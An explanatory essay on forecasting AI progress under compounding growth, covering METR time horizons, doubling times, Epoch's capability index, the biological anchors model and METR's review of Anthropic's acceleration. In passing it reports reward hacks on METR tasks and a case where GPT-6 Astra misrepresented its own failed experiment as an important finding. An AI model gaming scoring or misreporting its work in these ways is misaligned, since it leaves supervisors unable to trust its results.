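# Forecasting AI when its capabilities compound quickly, and how to act under the uncertainty

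## The argument and the terms it uses

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Governments rely on these estimates when they write rules, and students use them to choose a profession. For some years the main measures of AI capability have grown by a roughly constant factor every few months. According to one argument, such growth makes the most important changes hard to foresee, even for people who have followed the field for years, so a sensible plan should cover several possible futures instead of relying on a prediction of one.

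Mathematics is a recent example. In the middle of 2025, djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the headline news was that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest whose problems have known answers. The systems were still weak on harder problems. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, put the best models "well below expert level" on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. By August AI had begun to settle open questions, though according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), its greatest successes were all answers to problems that the twentieth-century mathematician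 Paul Erdős had posed.

The range then widened within weeks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release solved 63% of them in full and special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs. OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed far more often than it succeeded. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, sixteen months after the school contest. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI developer Anthropic,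 had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

AI improved less at other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index tests how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, to a standard that a client would accept. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Less than eight months later, the best score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That is a steep rise, but the best agent still failed about five projects out of six. A good forecast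 in 2025 would have had to predict both the rapid improvement and how much work agents still couldn't do.

### Compounding

A quantity compounds when it grows by a constant factor per period, so that each gain builds on all earlier gains. Savings that earn interest compound; coins that someone drops into a jar at a steady rate do not. The doubling time, d, is the time the quantity takes to double. If the quantity starts at x₀, then after a time t it stands at

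x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d).

The quantity is 2x₀ at t = d, 4x₀ at t = 2d, and so on. This is exponential growth, and a shorter doubling time d makes it faster.

Much of the discussion about AI uses the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025, partly because a percentage score stops at 100 and so cannot show whether growth is exponential (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026). A time horizon has no upper limit. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace,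 a 4-minute horizon would grow as follows.

| Doublings | Months | Time horizon (minutes) | Added by the latest doubling | Added by all earlier doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 28 | 64 | 32 | 28 |
| 5 | 35 | 128 | 64 | 60 |
| 6 | 42 | 256 | 128 | 124 |

These figures are calculated from the formula rather than observed. Sarma and colleagues report that METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The formula gives about an hour and a half.

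In every row after the starting one, the latest doubling adds 4 minutes more than all the earlier doublings together, and 4 minutes is the amount at the start. This holds for any doubling process. Take the starting amount as one unit. The doublings then add 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the first n of them add

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1.

If a quantity starts at 1 and keeps doubling, the first n doublings add S = 1 + 2 + … + 2^(n−1). Doubling every term gives 2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2^n, and subtracting S from 2S leaves S = 2^n − 1. The next doubling adds 2^n, which is one unit more than all the earlier doublings combined. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each doubling as bringing as much growth as the entire previous history, which is exactly true if the starting amount counts as part of that history. At the seven-month pace, ten doublings take almost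 six years, and the eleventh adds about as much growth in seven months as the first ten did together.

The same pace is a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, per year. When several things compound at once, their yearly factors multiply. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold.

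On an ordinary chart a compounding quantity seems to do nothing for a long time and then to hit a wall. A logarithmic scale removes that impression. Equal distances up the axis stand for equal factors and not for equal amounts, so the step from 4 minutes to 8 takes up as much room as the step from 40 hours to 80. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d,

a straight line that climbs one unit per doubling time. This gives analysts a first test for compounding: they plot the logarithms and look at whether the points lie on a line. It also explains the wall, which has no fixed position. Since x(t + s) = x(t) · 2^(s/d), the curve has the same shape from whatever date one starts to draw it, and the apparent bend always sits near the right-hand edge of the chart. The logarithmic scale has a drawback of its own. Four extra minutes and forty extra hours look alike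 on it, though an employer would hardly confuse the two.

### Changes, forecasts and uncertainty

A *change in kind* is a change in what a system can do, or in its effects on the world, that amounts to more than a higher score on the same measure. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% on freelance projects is a higher score. The step from contest problems to open ones is a change in kind, because solving an open problem, unlike solving a contest problem, produces new knowledge. Deciding what counts as a change in kind takes judgement. At some point on the way to 100%, clients will presumably stop hiring freelancers for certain jobs, which would also be a change in kind, but the definition of the score doesn't determine where that point is.

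A *level forecast* says how capable AI will be at a given time, and a *date forecast* says when AI will reach a given capability. METR made a level forecast in 2025 when it predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take humans a month. AI researchers made a date forecast in a large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, giving 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Under steady compounding, the formula converts one kind of forecast into the other. Solving it for time gives t = d · log₂(x/x₀), so going from a five-hour horizon to a forty-hour working week takes three doublings, or 21 months at the seven-month pace. A date forecast also needs a clearly defined threshold. The researchers in that survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after their date for machines that outperform humans at every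 task, although a casual reader might take the two for the same event.

*Deep uncertainty* differs from ordinary risk. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for situations where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Anyone can still name a probability under these conditions, but there is no shared basis for correcting someone who names a different one. A throw of two fair dice, by contrast, is an ordinary risk. Nobody knows the result in advance, but everyone agrees that there are 36 equally likely outcomes and that six of them make seven, so the chance of a seven is one in six. A casino can set its odds on that basis and count on a profit over many throws.

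AI progress fits this description. Forecasters, unlike a gambler rolling dice, don't even know which model to use. METR fits an exponential curve to its time horizons. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data, which by then ran to November 2025. An S-shaped curve climbs ever faster up to an inflection point and then gradually levels off, and their fit put that point in June 2025. They don't claim that a plateau is certain, and they think the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

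### The argument in numbered form

With these terms the argument has four premises.

1. AI capability compounds.
2. Under compounding, small errors about the rate of growth turn into large errors about the outcome.
3. Changes in kind occur at points that the trend does not mark.
4. People gained their experience of AI at lower levels of capability, and it carries over to higher levels only in part.

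The conclusion is that plans should not depend on one forecast, and three responses follow. The first is to spread effort across good and bad outcomes, partly through hedges, which are actions that help if the main plan does badly. The second is to monitor closely to gain warning time, the interval between a detectable signal and the event it warns of. The third is to keep options open for their option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of committing now.

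Genewein and colleagues make nearly all of this argument. They write that "uncertainty margins rapidly explode" under exponential growth, and that a mean or median prediction may be of little use for decisions. They recommend working with a range of forecasts, tracking key indicators and revising often. Sarma and colleagues give similar advice, drawing on defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

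Premises 1 and 2 concern the height of the curve. Premise 3 concerns what a given height means in practice, which would be a problem even for a forecaster who knew the height exactly. Premise 4 answers the objection to the first three that one could simply ask the people who have watched the field longest. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that acting on a wrong forecast is worse than taking the precautions. If the precautions were ruinous, a planner might do better to plan for the most likely future and accept the risk.

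Premise 1 has critics on both sides. Ge and colleagues suspect that the trend is a series of separate technologies, each of which eventually levels off. On their account, training models to reason step by step took over when gains from larger models and more data ran out, and growth will stay exponential only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's data and finds that other statistical models may summarise them better. The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that current types of language model can reach human-level intelligence at all. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems that speed up AI research could make growth faster than exponential, in which case premise 1 would underestimate it.

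Premise 2 follows arithmetically from premise 1, but the size of the errors about the rate remains an open question. Premise 3 faces an objection from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities result from all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measures show smooth improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did, and reject scenarios of sudden takeoff. They are not confident about long-range forecasts, however, and compare them to trying to predict electricity or computers at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, which they say would have been futile.

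Defenders of trend extrapolation dispute premise 4, or at least its scope. Sarma and colleagues say the method has a reasonable record in neighbouring fields, including Moore's law for computer chips, but warn that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI already does with some minimal competence, but poor for tasks it cannot yet do. For those, he would reason from how much computation and data the human brain needs, which makes him more hopeful about forecasting than someone who accepts the argument would be.

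The responses are also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against a hard-to-control superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Adopting such measures as a hedge would therefore be very risky itself.

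## How fast AI capability is growing, and how well this is measured

A measure of compounding AI capability must be able to keep growing. Percentage scores stop at 100%, and when researchers move to a harder benchmark, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, gives the example of GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, two models so far apart in ability that scores on separate benchmarks allow no meaningful comparison. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from this one measure, so it matters how METR constructs it.

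### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. It then pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, the square root of one times four. The suite that METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR could not get valid timings for 29% of them, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure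 instead.

Next, each AI model attempts every task six times, working through many steps with software tools. Reviewers check for reward hacks, which are runs where the model satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task. METR then has a list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time, and fits a logistic curve to it. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success, the curve is

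ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t.

A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. This model would have a 77% chance of success on a 32-minute task, a 23% chance on a 512-minute task, and an 80% chance on a task of about 26 minutes. A manager who needs four successes out of five could therefore give it only tasks up to about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

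Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the exponential pattern is a finding rather than something built into the method.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't even on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to each task. METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or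 a freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who already knows the project would often need less time.

### The doubling time since 2019

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the doubling time, which the original paper had put at seven months.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
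|---|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The yearly factors follow from the doubling times. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the top row uses the old estimates for these models.

Growth has been faster in recent years on both suites, but the measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released from 2023 on, it fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR changed the tasks. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

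Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, although it rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 started in this easier range in 2023, with a horizon of about three and a half minutes. But growth stayed fast above 30 minutes. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

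The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. The new task suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

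The November figure shows no return to the seven-month pace so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. The November figure is also evidence against the S-shaped curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, which has its inflection point in June 2025. METR had already objected to such curves because it saw no slowing in the data and because a curve fitted only to the rising part can put the eventual ceiling almost anywhere.

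### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time to estimate that length. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite and fails only a few of the longest ones, the fitted curve may cross 50% at a length where there are hardly any tasks. One more success or failure can then move the estimate by many hours.

Early in 2026, strong models reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time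 horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Sixteen hours is three times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from about half a year earlier, which fits a doubling time of between three and four months. But the horizon grew by a factor of only 1.6 if the lower end of the interval is right, and by a factor of ten if the upper end is. The two ends are 2.7 doublings apart, or almost ten months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling, so one measurement of this kind is weak evidence of whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

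Choices in the analysis matter more as the long tasks run out. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The effect on older models was smaller, so the mistake had also distorted the estimated growth rate. For the newest models, METR has also used other evidence. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success. It based this mainly on one exercise, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview.

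*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tested another weak point, the estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats each estimate as exact, even if it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less stable. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

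The difference between the two results follows from the logarithms. If every horizon is too low by the same factor c, then correcting it gives

log₂(c · x) = log₂ c + log₂ x.

A constant error factor of c moves the whole line up by log₂ c without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the November pace. The slope would be wrong only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and the public data cannot rule this out. Those people would have finished faster than typical professionals, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's line shows.

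A stable doubling time so far doesn't show which trajectory AI capability is following. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the January data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and WeirdML

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models from different years can be compared. The index uses item-response theory, which estimates how hard each test is and how able each test-taker is from the same set of results. If only the strongest models pass a benchmark, it is rated as hard, and passing it counts for more. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1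 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164.

Epoch found that the best score on the index has risen faster since 2024 than before, which agrees with METR's table. But the index alone cannot show that capability compounds, because its points have no meaning outside the index, so nobody can say what doubling a score of 166 would mean. A steady rise in ability could still go with compounding, as a version of METR's formula shows. If β is the same for every model, the horizon is 2^(α/β), so when α rises by a fixed amount each month, the horizon grows by a fixed factor. The same progress can therefore look linear in ability points and exponential in hours. This makes Premise 1 a claim about particular quantities, such as the length of tasks. A critic who prefers another scale could accept all the data and still deny that "capability" in general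 is exponential.

A second set of time horizons comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as recognising shapes from scattered points, many of which are noise. The benchmark's creator could not afford to pay people to do the tasks, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses four language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five score levels. On these estimates, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 (June 2023) to almost 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). METR's doubling time for models from 2023 on is close to this, at 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

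The hour estimates are doubtful. The four models' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold, and the creator's own guesses for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower than theirs. Rescaling everything to those guesses cuts the horizons by the same factors but lengthens the doubling time only to 5.7 months. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern in METR's data, where the growth rate was much more robust than the level. The agreement provides some evidence because the tasks and the source of the human times are different, but it isn't fully independent, since METR supports WeirdML and the benchmark is included in the ECI.

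WeirdML also casts some doubt on human time as a measure of difficulty. Models had shorter horizons on the high score levels than on the low ones, though a single curve should fit both if human time measures difficulty well. *WeirdML Time Horizons* suggests this may be because AI has a much bigger advantage on tasks that need a lot of routine code than on tasks that need a clever idea and little code, even when both would take a person a day.

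### Messy work, judgement and economic effect

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. In earlier studies, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of only on what a program could check. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

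The November update included tasks that call for judgement, chosen because they bear on whether AI can automate AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the same question from inside the company. In one of the update's tasks, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Grades like these don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on this kind of work will stay hard to establish. The evidence for premise 1 is strong for well-specified software tasks, but for work that depends on judgement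 it shows improvement and not yet a constant factor.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the famous charts are misleading because they differ so much from figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI at work inside the two companies. He converts ECI scores into METR's units and infers an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. The companies' own figures come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares the two kinds of figures for the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

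The 80% level probably exaggerates this gap. If one request in five is impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing, even a perfect model succeeds at most 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is a poor measure of its ability. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. That would be a more serious problem for premise 1 if it continued, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months, and a change in the mix of requests could hide that growth. Nobody disputes that there is a gap, since OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

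Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's own employees do and had people grade the results by the standard for employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's own index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

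A score of 82% means that a model's work satisfied 82% of the items on a grading list, including the easy ones, not that the model can take over 82% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who got that report would have to find the mistake and repeat the experiment, which could take longer than doing it properly in the first place.

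Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI's economic effect has lagged behind its benchmark scores. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them, so a higher score saves little labour until the work is good enough to use. Fable 5.1 could already make a basic chart that was usually acceptable on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

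## How small errors about growth become large errors about the future

METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, and its latest estimate is about 3.6 months. Even if growth holds steady from now on and a planner only has to choose between these two figures, the formula x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d) gives very different forecasts depending on which doubling time is used for d.

| Months ahead | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio of the two |
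|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 3.1 |
| 24 | 11-fold | 102-fold | 9.4 |
| 36 | 35-fold | 1,024-fold | 29 |

The last column compounds as well. If the longer doubling time is d₁ and the shorter is d₂, the ratio after t months is

2^(t/d₂) / 2^(t/d₁) = 2^(t · (1/d₂ − 1/d₁)).

If two forecasts assume doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months, the ratio between them doubles every 7.4 months. This part of premise 2 follows from arithmetic. The growth rate is in the exponent, so a fixed error in the rate produces an error in the outcome that grows exponentially.

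The difference between 7 and 3.6 months is a large error, though. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If a forecaster uses 3.6 months and the true doubling time is 10% longer, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.5 after two years, 1.9 after three and 2.9 after five. Most planners could tolerate that error for the first few years. The error compounds with each doubling, so it builds up sooner when growth is fast. At the old seven-month pace, the same 10% error would make a five-year forecast too high by a factor of only 1.7.

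An error in the starting level, by contrast, throws off the whole forecast by the same factor. A 10% error in the doubling time takes about four years to throw off a forecast as much as a starting level that is wrong by a factor of 2.3. Forecasts for the next year or two may therefore improve more from a better measurement of what AI can do now than from a better estimate of the trend.

Averaging the possibilities doesn't help much. If the planner gives each doubling time a probability of one half, the mean growth after three years is 530-fold, and the fast case supplies 97% of it. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 190-fold. Neither figure matches the growth in either case. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a mean or median prediction helps with decisions because of this kind of problem. They also point out that the uncertainties of separate growth factors compound. Estimates of the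 yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, for example, range from threefold to sixfold. Over ten years, the high estimate gives a total gain 1,024 times as large as the low one.

Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If the true figure is threefold, the job will still cost about $17,000 after ten years, but it will drop below $1,000 less than three years later. Cheap machine work on a large scale will arrive in either case.

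### Why dates are easier to forecast than levels

The cost example works because it concerns when a gain arrives, not how large the gain is by a given date. A 100-fold gain takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 46 months at the slow pace and 24 months at the fast one. A 10,000-fold gain takes 93 months or 48. The waiting time is t = d · log₂(x/x₀), where d is the doubling time and x/x₀ is the gain, so the two waits differ by the ratio of the doubling times, 1.9, whatever the target. Someone who overestimates a constant doubling time by a factor of two will wait half as long as expected, but that error cannot grow into a factor of 29 in the waiting time.

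A vague target also adds little error to a date forecast. If a threshold turns out to be three times higher than the forecaster thought, reaching it takes 1.6 more doublings, or about six months at the fast pace.

A forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, shows both effects. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) forecast when AI developers would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between January and April, he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The formula gives a similar date. The shorter doubling time reduces his original wait of about 46 months to 34, and the lower requirement takes off another six, which leads to spring 2028.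 The match is only rough because his model does not assume a constant doubling time, but the example shows that revisions this large can move a date by only about a year and a half.

However, date forecasts lose this advantage if growth levels off below the threshold, because the date never comes and the error is unlimited.

How large an error becomes also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Genewein and colleagues note that exponential growth in computing power could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in what AI can do. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, a forecast that is wrong about computing power by a factor of 1,000 is wrong about ability by only three steps. Premise 2, like premise 1, therefore applies only to particular quantities, such as task length or cost.

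### The biological anchors model

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, would arrive. Her report, which became known as the "biological anchors" model, gave a 10% chance of it arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain and biological evolution as points of comparison. She then projected the price of computation, developers' spending on it, and the efficiency of their algorithms. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when a developer can afford the required computation, which falls as algorithms improve.

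For algorithms, she assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. This was more cautious than the only study of the question, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which covered image recognition and found a halving every 16 months. Halving every two and a half years means that efficiency grows about 1.3-fold a year, while the later estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite range from threefold to sixfold. Over ten years, algorithms would become 16 times as efficient at her rate, compared with about 59,000 times at a threefold yearly gain.

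The effect on the date is much smaller. For the other two trends, Genewein and colleagues use yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware and 2.5 for spending. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows about fivefold a year with Cotra's figure for algorithms and about elevenfold with the threefold figure. A ten-billion-fold increase takes a little over 14 years at the first rate and nine and a half at the second. A 3,700-fold error in one input therefore shifts the date by about five years, which still matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to act in this decade or the next.

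It is less clear how much of Cotra's original date this one input explains. In 2022, when she brought her median forward to about 2040, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply that algorithms improve faster. She attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion rather than to events. Some critics suspect that a model with so many adjustable inputs would have produced a respectable-sounding date anyway. But she had little freedom to adjust the input that turned out to be furthest off, because there was only one study of algorithmic progress.

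### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Cotra's model got the size of a growth rate wrong. A rate can also change after someone has measured it correctly, and the most direct evidence that this has happened comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast the company's models were improving, and why. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Before this study, most details of this kind had come from the AI companies, Chan and Huamani (2026)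 write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

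Brinsa explains that the interval covers the error in each model's score but not the uncertainty from the choice of models. It also assumes a particular distribution of question difficulty, which affects how far apart the best models' scores are. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

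Acceleration multiplies the exponent, so an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers very different outcomes, even though it may look fairly narrow. A quantity that used to double every seven months would grow 35-fold in two years if its growth rate rose by a factor of 1.5, and almost 780-fold if it rose by a factor of 2.8.

#### A jump or a steeper slope

A single jump in ability can look like acceleration if the measurement covers only a short time. Claude Mythos belonged to a new class of larger models, and from public models alone one could argue that it caused a step up, after which progress continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they continue the steeper line. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's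 Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The difference is important for forecasting because a jump raises all later levels by a fixed factor, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the gap.

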